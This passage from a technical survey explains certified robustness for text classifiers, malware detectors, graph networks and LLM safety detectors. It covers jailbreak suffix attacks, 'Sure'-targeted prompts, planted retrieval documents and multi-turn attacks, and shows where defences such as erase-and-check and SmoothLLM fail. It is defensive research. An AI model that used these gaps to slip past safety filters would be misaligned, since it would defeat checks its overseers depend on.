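If A has 0.80 of the vote, the worst case places 0.40 of it in the first group, where it shrinks to 0.15 under the altered text. The remaining 0.40 is in the second group and doesn't change. A's share is therefore at least 0.55, so the answer is certified. Any vote above 0.75 would be enough.

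*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed size with the best-value goods and may cut the last item to fit. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies safety detectors this way, but with a tighter bound for base classifiers that always give the same answer to the same noisy text. Such a classifier can't split a text between two classes, so the bound is tightened by forbidding those splits.

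With the noise in this example, every change of r words gives the same table of ratios, so one calculation per r covers all attacks of that size. Lee and colleagues' calculation for ImageNet took about four days for each r and noise level, because they grouped outcomes by their exact probabilities and used exact integer arithmetic, but the results apply to any classifier for images of that size. Grouping outcomes by ratio alone takes much less computation, since r changes produce at most 2r + 1 different ratios.

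Lee and colleagues measured how many safe images the certificate misses because of its worst-case assumption. They used black-and-white images of digits, which are small enough for a computer to try every change of one or two pixels. The certificate covered 92.1% of the test images against one changed pixel, while the exhaustive search found that 95.4% were safe. For two changed pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%.

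The same experiment shows that a proof matched to the noise can certify more changes. Flipping black and white pixels at random is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise and rounding the result, so the Gaussian theorem also applies. For the same network, it certified an average of 1.8 changed pixels, compared with 3.5 for the discrete proof. The Gaussian result is weaker because it must also hold for base classifiers that use details the rounding removes.

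### Masking words

The simplest noise for text hides words. RanMASK, a method by Jiehang Zeng and colleagues, masks a fixed share of the words at random and takes a vote among the base classifier's answers. The worst case is easy to find because noisy copies of the original fall into two groups. A copy that shows at least one of the words the attacker changed cannot come from the altered text, while a copy that hides all of them is equally likely to come from either text. In the worst case, as many of A's votes as possible come from the first group. A loses all of those votes when the text is altered and keeps the rest.

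A's share can therefore fall by at most Δ, the probability that at least one changed word is visible. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, write it as

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where n is the number of words in the text, s the number left visible, d the number changed, and C(n, s) the number of ways to choose s words out of n. A is safe if pA − Δ is above one half. This is the same arithmetic as counting the votes that a patch can reach, with probabilities in place of counts.

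Suppose the attacker changes two words in a 50-word text. If the noise keeps 5 words, both changed words are hidden with probability (45/50) · (44/49) = 0.81. The vote can shift by at most 0.19, so a top-class probability above 0.69 is enough to certify the prediction. If the noise keeps 25 words, both are hidden with probability 0.24 and the vote can shift by up to 0.76. Even a unanimous vote could then fall to 0.24, so no prediction can be certified.

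| Words kept out of 50 | Largest shift, 1 word changed | 2 words changed | 4 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

A shift of 0.5 or more rules out a certificate. Masking half of the words, which already makes a text hard to read, is therefore not enough to certify even one changed word. With 5 words kept, at most six changed words can be certified, however clear the vote.

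The maximum shift in a class's probability depends on the share of words kept, not the number. Keeping 25 words of a 500-word text limits the shift from two changed words to 0.10. Long texts are therefore much easier to certify than short ones, because 25 words are often enough to identify the topic or sentiment.

For very short texts, masking can produce the unwanted certificate that Huang and colleagues describe. Suppose the noise keeps one word of "He likes cat", and the base classifier answers "positive" whether that word is "He", "likes" or "cat". Changing "likes" to "hates" affects only one of the three votes, so the smoothed classifier still answers "positive", which is wrong even though the certificate is valid.

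### Allowing only synonyms

One remedy is to limit the attacker to word substitutions that should not change the meaning. Each word has a list of permitted replacements, and the attacker may replace any number of words. A 20-word sentence with five options per word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions.

Robin Jia and colleagues certified text classifiers against such attacks in 2019 with bound propagation. A language network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. The method draws a box around the vectors of a word and its permitted replacements, then computes intervals through the network as it would for an image. If "good", "fine" and "nice" had the vectors (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.4), the box would run from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second. One calculation covers all 95 trillion sentences, and the guarantee is deterministic.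 But the box also contains points such as (0.6, 0.3) that belong to no word, so the bounds are already loose before the first layer. As with images, the network needs special training to keep the intervals narrow.

SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu proposed in 2020, uses smoothing and so works with any network. The noise replaces words at random with similar ones, and the proof depends on how much the lists of similar words overlap. Suppose "good" and "fine" each have a list of ten equally likely replacements, and the lists share eight words. Swapping "good" for "fine" can then change a class's share of the vote by at most 0.2. Three such swaps can change it by at most 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. SAFER's certificate gets weaker as more words have lists with little overlap, whereas the masking certificate depends only on how many words the attacker changes.

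Both methods depend on the quality of their synonym lists. In an example from Wang and colleagues, replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a sentence about an airline's response to delayed flights can change a language model's judgement from positive to something else. This change is an error only if the two words mean the same thing here, which no proof can settle. A synonym certificate also doesn't cover attacks that add a word or use a replacement that isn't on the list.

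CluCERT tries to combine the two approaches. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. CluCERT then masks words and fills the gaps with synonyms, so that the base classifier gets a complete sentence. It converts the noisy sentences into vectors, groups them by meaning and counts only the votes of the largest group. Wang and colleagues replace the masking limit Δ with γΔ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and represents how stable the filling-in step is.

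These steps may violate assumptions that the certificate depends on. The opponent in the masking proof can achieve the full shift Δ, so justifying a γ below 1 requires information beyond the votes. With γ = 0.5, a shift of 0.76, which is too large to certify with any vote, becomes 0.38, and any vote above 0.88 is enough for a certificate. The masking proof also requires the filled-in word to reveal nothing about the hidden one, but looking up a synonym requires knowing the hidden word.

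Counting only the largest group can also make the radius too large, as Khilji and colleagues showed for confidence filters. The radius applies to the shortened text, and changing one word of the original could lead the language model to select several different words. CluCERT's radii are therefore conditional guarantees, and comparing them directly with masking certificates would be misleading.

### Insertions and deletions

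Inserting one word at the start of a text moves every later word by one position, so if we compare the two texts position by position, nearly every word has changed. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, avoids this problem and can count changes to words or bytes as well as characters.

RS-Del obtains edit-distance certificates by deleting elements at random. The certificate covers insertions and replacements as well as deletions, even though the noise only deletes. This works because smoothing requires only that two nearby inputs produce similar noisy copies, and deletion can make the copies similar by removing the elements where the inputs differ.

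Let p be the probability that the noise deletes a given element. If the attacker replaces r elements, the noise deletes all r of those positions with probability pʳ, and the remaining copies then look the same for both inputs. A's share can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and A is safe if

pA − 1 + pʳ ≥ ½.

If the attacker only inserts r elements, the noise removes all of them with probability pʳ, so A's share is still at least pʳ · pA. If the attacker only deletes r elements, the noise would have deleted the same elements from the original with probability pʳ, so the rivals' share after the attack is at most (1 − pA)/pʳ.

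With p = 0.9 and pA = 0.95, the certificate covers 21 deletions, 6 insertions or 5 replacements. If an attacker can mix all three, the limit is 5 edits in total, because replacements do the most damage. Many different deletions can produce the same shortened text, so the exact worst case is impractical to compute. Huang and colleagues instead compare the original and altered texts through their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that deletions alone can produce from both. The resulting radius may therefore not be the largest possible.

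They tested RS-Del on MalConv, a network that detects malware from raw bytes. The table shows results for one collection of Windows programs. The last column gives the largest radius the formula allows, found by setting pA to 1.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius, in bytes | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
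| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

MalConv was still 96.5% accurate after the noise deleted 99.5% of the bytes. The vote was nearly unanimous for at least half of the files, so at these deletion rates the formula limits the median radius, and a better network would hardly increase it. The noise did more harm on a second collection, where deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

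A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the first collection, but edits that small can matter. Huang and colleagues ran a standard set of hand-written malware rules and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with a change that the certificate covers. Attacks on neural detectors often change much more, and four of the six published attacks in the tests went far beyond the certified distance.

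Attackers want malware to look harmless and have little reason to make harmless files look like malware. Huang and colleagues therefore lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy.

### Deleting more from longer texts

*CERT-ED* (2024), from the same group, applies deletion to words, with one deletion rate for all texts. In *AdaptDel* (2025), Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues let the rate rise with text length. Their rule for film reviews deletes at least 90% of the words, and in reviews of above-average length it deletes enough to leave 23 words on average. A 1,000-word review therefore loses about 97.7% of its words, which raises the largest possible radius from 6 to about 30 if we ignore small changes in the rate.

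As with Gaussian noise, letting the noise depend on the input requires a new proof. Inserting a word changes the length and therefore the deletion rate, so the proof uses the rates before and after the insertion. It groups the noisy copies by how many words they retain, then applies the greedy method. The number of retained words determines how much more likely a copy is under one rate than under the other. The proof stays manageable because a few edits can change the length, and so the rate, only slightly.

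The table gives Huang and colleagues' results for four tasks. Each cell shows accuracy without an attack (in per cent), then the mean certified radius (in number of words). Misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero. AdaptDel+ tests several deletion rates on the training data and chooses one for each range of text lengths.

| Task (mean length in words) | Undefended accuracy | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
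|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings (134) | 69.3 | 57.2 / 0.61 | 58.6 / 0.75 | 57.0 / 0.99 | 56.2 / 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews (231) | 93.5 | 86.9 / 2.33 | 88.3 / 2.35 | 88.0 / 2.86 | 88.1 / 2.77 |
| Spam detection (228) | 98.0 | 97.7 / 5.09 | 97.8 / 5.03 | 97.7 / 6.25 | 96.9 / 12.35 |
| Unreliable news (270) | 99.2 | 97.9 / 4.83 | 98.2 / 4.94 | 97.9 / 5.65 | 95.1 / 10.69 |

RanMASK's radii cover only word replacements, while those of the other methods also cover insertions and deletions. CERT-ED's guarantee is therefore broader at about the same radius, and its accuracy is slightly higher. CERT-ED is also faster than RanMASK because its base classifier processes shorter texts. Certifying a film review took 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 with CERT-ED and 1.8 with AdaptDel+.

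Adapting the deletion rate helps most with spam and unreliable news. On these tasks, CERT-ED's mean radius is about 5, close to the limit of 6 set by its deletion rate, so only a higher rate could raise it much. Yelp reviews are harder because the classifier has to choose among five ratings, and the tenth of a short review left after deletion is often not enough to tell four stars from five. All four methods lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy on Yelp, and the mean radius stays below one word.

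Huang and colleagues also report that AdaptDel's certificates cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier ones. This corresponds to only about five more edited words, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by more than a million. They also accepted a 5% chance that a certificate is false, compared with the usual 0.1% for images.

Larger certificates did not mean better resistance to actual attacks. TextFooler is a standard attack that replaces important words with similar ones, and it can change many more words than any of these radii cover. On 200 film reviews, it reduced accuracy from 86% to 48.5% for AdaptDel, from 88% to 53% for CERT-ED and from 88% to 43% for RanMASK. An unsmoothed network trained to resist attacks fell from 94% to 10%. Smoothing helped well beyond the certified radius, but AdaptDel did no better than CERT-ED.

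### Adding noise to word vectors

Gaussian noise makes sense once a network has turned words into vectors. Text-CRS (Zhang et al., 2024) adds noise to these vectors and shuffles their order. It certifies an ℓ2 radius around the vectors together with limited reordering.

Such a radius covers a word replacement only if the new word's vector lies inside the ball, and most points in the ball don't correspond to any word. According to Huang and colleagues' AdaptDel paper, these certificates typically fail to cover even a single arbitrary edit. They can still be useful against synonym swaps when the synonyms' vectors are very close together.

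Gaussian and discrete noise can also be used together when the input combines text with an image. An attacker may change both, and separate certificates for the text and the image do not together provide a joint certificate. Delattre and colleagues solve this by sorting the outcomes by the product of the text's ratio and the image's.

Suppose the text is masked, A has 90% of the vote, and changing two words can shift the vote by 0.19, as in the 50-word example. In the worst case, A loses all 0.19, which leaves it with 0.71 of the remaining 0.81, or 88%. The Gaussian proof then applies to this remainder, where A needs more than 0.5/0.81, or 62%, to keep its overall majority. With σ = 0.5, this gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 for the image, compared with 0.64 if the text cannot change.

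### Measuring smoothness inside the network

Sun and colleagues avoid choosing a distance between texts. Their property, knowledge continuity, uses the distance between two texts' hidden representations, the vectors that a network computes at one of its inner layers. It compares this distance with the difference in loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The network is ε-knowledge continuous at that layer if the average of

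|loss(x) − loss(x′)| / (hidden distance between x and x′)

over random pairs of texts is less than ε.

An advantage of using the loss is that the classifier can change its answer when a changed word changes the correct answer. A sentiment classifier should give different answers for "I am happy" and "I am sad", and if it gets both right, the loss is small for both. A certificate for one changed word would instead require it to give the same answer for both.

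The definition implies a probabilistic guarantee. If two texts are less than δ apart and their losses differ by more than η, the ratio of loss difference to distance is above η/δ. Since the average ratio is below ε, at most a share εδ/η of random pairs can meet both conditions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = η = 0.5, the limit is 5% of all pairs. But two random texts are rarely very similar. If only 1% of pairs are less than 0.5 apart, the guarantee would hold even if the losses differed by more than 0.5 in every one of those pairs.

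Sun and colleagues state a stronger theorem about the texts near a chosen reference set S. It limits the share of these texts whose loss differs from that of other texts by more than η on average. When the distances have no upper limit, the bound is

εδ / (η · (1 − P(S))),

where P(S) is the probability that a random text belongs to S.

This bound cannot hold in general. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of texts, and these form a tight cluster at a distance of 10 from all the others. If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer a loss of 0, ε is about 0.002. Let S be the cluster, with δ = 1 and η = 0.9. The formula gives a limit of 0.2%, but the only texts within a distance of 1 of the cluster are those in it, and they all have a loss of 1, so the true share is 100%. Part of the error is that the formula uses 1 − P(S), here 99%, as a lower limit on the probability that a text lies near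 S, when that probability is 1%.

Even a corrected theorem would not protect against someone who chooses which words to change. An average over ordinary texts can be small even if a few texts are extremely fragile, and an attacker looks for those. The altered text may also almost never occur naturally, so it has almost no weight in the average. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover attacks from outside the data distribution.

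Certifying a change of two words also requires a limit on how far that change can move the hidden representation. Attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant to provide a general limit. Sun and colleagues say that their certification method may not be directly informative for text without a way to map hidden representations back to inputs. Delattre and colleagues likewise distinguish knowledge continuity from a worst-case certificate with an explicit limit on the attacker.

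Knowledge continuity may be more useful as a training method. Sun and colleagues added an estimate of the average ratio to the training loss. This raised accuracy on film reviews attacked with TextFooler from 47.9% to 75.1% for the language model BERT and from 63.9% to 87.8% for GPT-2. They chose which layers to smooth partly based on where TextFooler did the most damage, and they limited the attack to 300 queries per review. A stronger attack, or one that exploits other layers, could reduce these gains.

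## What can be certified about a large language model?

A certificate needs a fixed list of possible answers, but a chatbot's reply is free text. Two replies can differ in every word and both be acceptable, so proving that the reply stays the same would be pointless. Most researchers instead certify a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a safety detector flags a prompt as harmful. They want to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to make the model write something it would otherwise refuse to.

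Chen and colleagues describe three decisions that one could certify: the detector's verdict, whether the reply begins with "Sure", and a judge's verdict on whether the reply is safe. The second is relevant because many automated attacks are designed to elicit that word, but certifying it does not protect against attacks with a different target.

Certifying the judge's verdict would come closest to what users want, but the bounds are too weak for this. If the noise masks each token with probability 0.25, changing two tokens can cut the guaranteed probability of a safe reply from 100% to 6%. A detector can still use a guarantee this low if it flags noisy copies of harmless prompts at an even lower rate.

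### A detector with a very low threshold

Chen and colleagues build their base detector by instructing an ordinary language model to answer "safe" or "unsafe". They test two kinds of noise, both of which change each token independently with probability β. Masking noise hides the token, and uniform noise replaces it with a different random token. A second model then repairs the noisy text before the detector reads it, much as a denoiser cleans a noisy image.

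For masking noise, the proof is the one for masked words in a text classifier. The vote can fall by at most the probability that at least one of the d changed tokens stays visible, which here is 1 − β^d. If the detector flags a share pA of the noisy copies of a harmful prompt, it still flags at least

pA − (1 − β^d)

of them after the attack. With β = 0.1, pA = 0.995 and two changed tokens, this is 0.995 − 0.99 = 0.005. A majority vote could certify nothing here. Chen and colleagues instead count a prompt as harmful if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000.

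They chose this threshold using harmless prompts. If the detector flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt, the true rate at which it flags such copies is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence. They checked the threshold on the same prompts, so the check doesn't show how often the detector would flag new harmless prompts. The certificates also depend heavily on the threshold. In six configurations with an average radius of about 1.6 tokens, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average to zero.

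A low threshold also means the detector must sample many noisy copies. If an attack pushes the flagged share down to the threshold, a sample of 100 copies has less than a 0.5% chance of containing even one flagged copy. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 100,000 copies.

In theory, uniform noise is at least as good as masking for the same pA and β, as long as β is not extremely high. The advantage comes from noisy copies in which a random replacement matches the attacker's word. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this almost never happens, so the two certificates are nearly identical. In practice, uniform noise often does slightly worse because the repair model's input doesn't show which words the noise has changed.

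### Why 2.02 and 6.41 are not comparable

The table shows Chen and colleagues' average certified radii, in changed tokens, on 50 harmful requests. The last row gives the largest radius the masking formula allows when the detector flags all one million noisy copies.

| Detector and noise | Changes anywhere, β = 0.1 | Changes after the tenth token, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, uniform | 2.02 | – |
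| Llama-3-8B, uniform | 1.54 | 6.41 |
| Llama-3-8B, masking | 1.82 | 6.57 |
| Largest possible radius, masking | 4 | 7 |

Llama-3-8B's radius of 6.41, in the right-hand column, is for a suffix setting, in which the attacker can't change the first ten tokens. Its radius is only 1.54 when the attacker may change any token, so the larger figure doesn't make it a more robust detector than GPT-4o. In the suffix setting, Chen and colleagues add 20 repetitions of a filler string to the end of the request and apply noise only after the tenth token. The requests are short, so the protected tokens can contain much of the harmful content. The radius counts replacements within the padded region, so it doesn't certify the detector against an attacker who appends six tokens of their own.

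Typical suffix attacks are much longer. Those in Chen and colleagues' tests append 20 tokens, and noise with β = 0.25 hides all 20 in only about one copy in a trillion. The detector's threshold would have to be even lower, and checking a single harmless prompt at that threshold would take about five trillion noisy copies.

Heavier noise raises the limit. With masking, the average radius was 12.35 at β = 0.5, and it is infinite at β = 1 because the detector effectively reads only the ten protected tokens. Nothing after the tenth token can then change the verdict, even when it should. Chen and colleagues point out that a harmful request followed by "Do not answer this" may reasonably count as harmless, so a very large radius against suffixes isn't desirable.

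They also estimated the largest radius a certificate should have, by judging how many tokens must be removed from each request before its harmful meaning disappears and subtracting one. The average was 2.12, so GPT-4o's 2.02 leaves little room for improvement on short requests. When they lengthened the prompts by repeating each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.6, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B with uniform noise at β = 0.25 reached only 6.62, because the formula limits it to about seven tokens. None of these certificates covers insertions or deletions.

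### Fine-tuning a model to read masked prompts

The vote is more decisive if the model can recognise harmful requests with most of the words missing. To achieve this, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, fine-tune a model on randomly masked prompts. At run time they leave the system prompt and chat template intact, show the model random subsets of the user's tokens, and take a vote between refusing and complying. The guarantee comes from this masking, and the fine-tuning can only improve the vote, as with training on noisy images.

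Let ρ be the probability that the visible subset contains none of the changed tokens. By the same masking argument, the lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ). Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but in their theorem they require only that the lead exceed 1 − 2ρ.

An example shows that the weaker condition is wrong. Suppose each masked copy leaves 70% of the tokens visible, and the model always refuses when a certain word is visible and refuses half the time when it is hidden. The model then refuses 85% of the masked copies, a lead of 0.70. For one changed token ρ is 0.3, so the stated condition requires a lead of only 0.4 and would certify the refusal. But if an attacker replaces the word with one that makes the model comply whenever it is visible, refusals drop to 15%.

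Cheng and colleagues recommend showing 70% of the tokens. At that setting, the correct condition would require a lead of more than 1.4 to certify even one changed token, and no lead can exceed 1. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against one attack, but the condition stated in their own theorem allows at most seven, even with 100,000 unanimous votes.

The correct condition does allow certificates when the model sees fewer than half of the tokens. When the model sees 10% of them, the condition permits certificates for up to six changed tokens, but the model scores only 34.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 67.9% when it sees 70%.

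### Erase-and-check

In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which certifies a detector without using noise. In its simplest form, it deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on, up to d tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

If an attacker appends up to d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original. This involves no sampling, and the certified accuracy on harmful requests is at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them.

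The cost depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. The table gives the number of checks for a 50-token prompt.

| Where the added tokens may be | Most tokens added | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 20,876 |
| Scattered anywhere | 5 | 2,369,936 |

Every extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks produce a false alarm 19% of the time. The guarantee covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't limit these errors. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that with this defence in place, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy in following ordinary instructions fell from 63.2% to 47.2%, and that of Vicuna, a smaller open model, fell from 38.1% to 19.3%.

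Erase-and-check also assumes that the original request is still present in full. If the attacker rewords it, no deletion will recover it.

### Guarantees that assume the attack is fragile

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects the chatbot itself rather than a separate detector. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It refuses the prompt if most of the replies are refusals.

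Its guarantee depends on the assumption that the attacker's string stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Given k, one can calculate the probability that a random copy disables the attack, and from that the probability that the vote ends in a refusal. If each copy disables the attack with probability 0.8, the probability that at least five out of ten do so is 99.4%.

The calculation is correct, but nobody knows k for an attack that doesn't exist yet, and an attacker who knows about the defence can look for a string that still works after more changes. SmoothLLM therefore has no certified radius of its own. Chen and colleagues get one by applying SmoothLLM's character noise to a detector and measuring the vote on each prompt. For GPT-4o, the average radius was 3.84 changed characters, less than one ordinary word.

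Lin and colleagues extend SmoothLLM with a repair step. After disrupting each copy of the prompt, they correct its spelling, paraphrase it or summarise it, so the model gets readable text. In their tests, the method blocked more attacks than SmoothLLM and did less harm to ordinary use.

Their theorem again concerns only the vote. Let a be the probability that the model refuses one disrupted and repaired copy, and N the number of copies. The system refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

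a ≥ ½ + √(log(1/ε)/(2N)).

With their usual ten copies, a 99% guarantee requires *a* to be at least 0.98. An exact calculation shows that about 0.79 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. More importantly, the theorem assumes a value for *a* and does not limit how far an attacker can reduce it by choosing a different prompt.

They try to fill this gap by assuming that a rises at a rate of at least L as the noise changes a larger share q of the text. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast something changes, and this argument needs a lower limit. The assumption means that more disruption always makes refusal more likely by at least a fixed amount, which is close to what a guarantee would have to prove.

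### Answering from each document separately

Many systems look up documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. An attacker who can plant a document may control the answer. RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the model answer the question separately from each document and then combines the answers. A planted document can affect only one of these answers, so the vote-counting proof applies.

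RobustRAG can certify both generated text and a choice from a list. One version extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from them. For example, if an attacker controls two of ten documents, the minimum could be three answers.

- A keyword that appears only in the attacker's two answers is never kept.
- A keyword that appears in three or more of the eight honest answers is always kept.
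- A keyword that appears in one or two honest answers may be kept or dropped, depending on what the attacker does.

Certifying a question means generating and scoring the final answer for every choice of two documents and every combination of the uncertain keywords. The lowest score is a guaranteed minimum for the quality of the answer, as long as the model always writes the same text from the same keywords. The certificate holds whatever the planted documents contain, but only up to a fixed number of them. RobustRAG also does poorly on questions that require combining facts from several documents, because each initial answer draws on only one.

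### Conversations of several turns

The guarantees so far cover a single prompt, but an attacker can work towards a harmful reply over several turns. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) look for a lower bound on the probability that all k turns of a conversation stay safe. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, regardless of what happened earlier and what the attacker does next, then all k turns are safe with probability at least p^k. For p = 0.95, this bound is about 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. They prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

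They represent the state of a conversation as a point in a space with safe and unsafe regions. One of their assumptions, safety persistence, is that with probability at least b, the state ends a turn in the safe region and keeps a fixed share of its previous distance from the unsafe one. The conversation is then safe with probability at least b^k, which they present as an improvement whenever b is larger than p.

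The worst-case probability of a safe turn, p, can never be smaller than b, because every turn that meets the persistence condition is also safe. In the experiments with Llama-2, b was 0.79 and p was 0.78, which is possible only because both figures are estimates.

The other assumption is that conversations fall into clusters and rarely move between them. The overall safety rate is then the product of the rates for staying within a cluster and for moving to another, taken along the worst path. This can give a better result than p^k if moves are risky but rare. But the attacker helps steer the conversation, so the number of moves also needs a proven limit.

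Liu and colleagues combine the two assumptions and report a bound of 0.55 for GPT-4o after five turns and 0.32 after ten, compared with 0.44 and 0.20 for the simple product. These figures are estimates rather than certificates. Each rate should be the worst over all conversations in a cluster and all allowed messages, but they estimate it from 100 samples per cluster, and they form the clusters from 500 safe conversations that may not resemble attacks. Even if the rates were exact, the guarantee would cover only changes of up to five characters to each expected message, whereas real multi-turn attacks use entirely new messages.

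### Text and images together

A harmless caption on a harmless photograph can make a hateful meme, so a filter has to judge the two together, and an attacker can alter both. Delattre and colleagues apply their joint certificate for masked or replaced words and Gaussian image noise to LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that reads text and images. The certificate computes the exact joint worst case given only the filter's vote on the unaltered input, so this guarantee is much better founded than the multi-turn one.

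They collected 400 memes that the filter flagged only when it saw the text and image together. The table gives the average certified radii for the 100 memes on which at least one of the compared methods could certify something. The image radius in the bottom row also allows for one changed token in the suffix.

| Noise | Image radius (ℓ2) | Suffix tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
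| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

Protecting both inputs reduces the certified radius only slightly compared with protecting one. However, the averages leave out 300 memes. If none of those has a certificate, as the selection rule implies, the average text radius over all 400 is about 0.8 tokens. When the attacker may change words anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covers an average of 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text alone.

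The image radii are larger than those for ordinary image classifiers mostly because of the threshold. Delattre and colleagues use the same threshold as Chen and colleagues, 0.0046%. At that threshold, with σ = 1, a filter that flags half of the noisy copies has an image radius of 3.9, whereas its radius under a majority vote would be zero. Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on harmless text prompts for a different detector, so it doesn't show how often LLaVA-Guard would flag harmless memes.

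## How are graphs, control policies and network traffic certified?

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as research papers joined by citations or bank accounts joined by payments. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of the nodes around it. In every layer, each node receives a message from each of its neighbours, so with two layers a node's classification depends on everything up to two steps away. An attacker can therefore change a node's classification without altering the node itself. For example, a fraudster might make a few small payments to respectable accounts.

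Researchers often test graph certificates on Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 papers, 7,981 links and seven topics. Each paper's features record which of 2,879 words appear in its abstract. The usual distance is the number of links added or deleted, a form of ℓ0 distance.

### Why equal noise ruins a sparse graph

A computer can store the links as a table with one entry for each pair of papers, 1 for a link and 0 for no link. The likelihood-ratio certificate for discrete noise applies directly to this table. The obvious noise flips every entry with the same small probability, which adds far more links than it removes because nearly all the entries are 0. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, calculate that a flip rate of 1% would give each paper in Cora-ML about 28 random links, compared with an average of about 6 real ones.

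A rate of 1% is also far too low for a useful certificate. If an attacker deletes one link, that link appears in 99% of the noisy copies of the original graph but only 1% of the noisy copies of the altered graph. The two sets of copies barely overlap, so the winning class needs about 99.5% of the vote to be safe against a single change.

Bojchevski and colleagues solve this with sparsity-aware smoothing, which deletes existing links with a high probability p₋ and adds missing ones with a very low probability p₊. Suppose p₋ is 0.6 and p₊ is 0.0001, so that the noise adds only about 0.3 links per paper. The table shows what happens at these rates to one link that the attacker deletes.

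| Noisy copy | Probability, original graph | Probability, altered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the link | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| Does not show it | 0.60 | 0.9999 |

Suppose class A has 75% of the vote. In the worst case, 40 percentage points of that come from copies that show the link, and A loses almost all of them. The other 35 points come from copies without the link. These copies are 1.67 times as likely under the altered graph, so the 35 points grow to 58 and A still wins.

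Adding a link reverses the two columns. A's 75% vote can now come entirely from copies that do not show the link, in which case it falls to 45%. Certifying one added link requires a vote above 83%, compared with 70% for one deleted link. The gap widens when the attack changes more links. If the noise deletes 80% of links and adds none, a 95% vote certifies up to ten deletions or two additions, and no vote can certify more than three additions.

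As with text, the number of groups to sort depends only on the size of the attack. An attack with *a* additions and *d* deletions gives *a* + *d* + 1 groups. Bojchevski and colleagues certified all the graph's test papers in under 25 minutes, using a million noisy copies.

The same method certifies changes to the words in the papers. When every entry had a 10% chance of being flipped, the average certified radius was about two added or two deleted words. With rates of 60% for deletions and 1% for additions, the average radius was 10 deleted words or 3.4 added ones. Links were harder to certify than words. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three networks they tested was really robust to changes in links.

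Deletion certificates are useful even though attackers mostly add links, because the graph a deployed system receives may already contain the attacker's links. If the answer on that graph is certified against ten deletions, it is also the answer on the clean graph, as long as the attacker added no more than ten links. But the attack may have lowered the vote too far for the answer to be certified.

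### Rewiring the noisy graph

To certify 20 additions, the noise has to add many links. With p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.6, an absent link appears in 20% of the noisy copies and a real one in 40%. Copies of the original and altered graphs therefore overlap well, and with two classes a vote above 97.8% is enough to certify the 20 additions. But each paper then has about 560 random links and only two or three real ones.

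*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cleans each noisy graph before the network classifies it. Its best method, SimAug, learns from the features how likely two papers are to be linked. It removes noisy links between dissimilar papers and adds links between very similar ones. It sets its thresholds from the noise rates, so it removes more links when the noise adds more. The certificate stays valid because the cleaning step counts as part of the base classifier, as a denoiser does for images.

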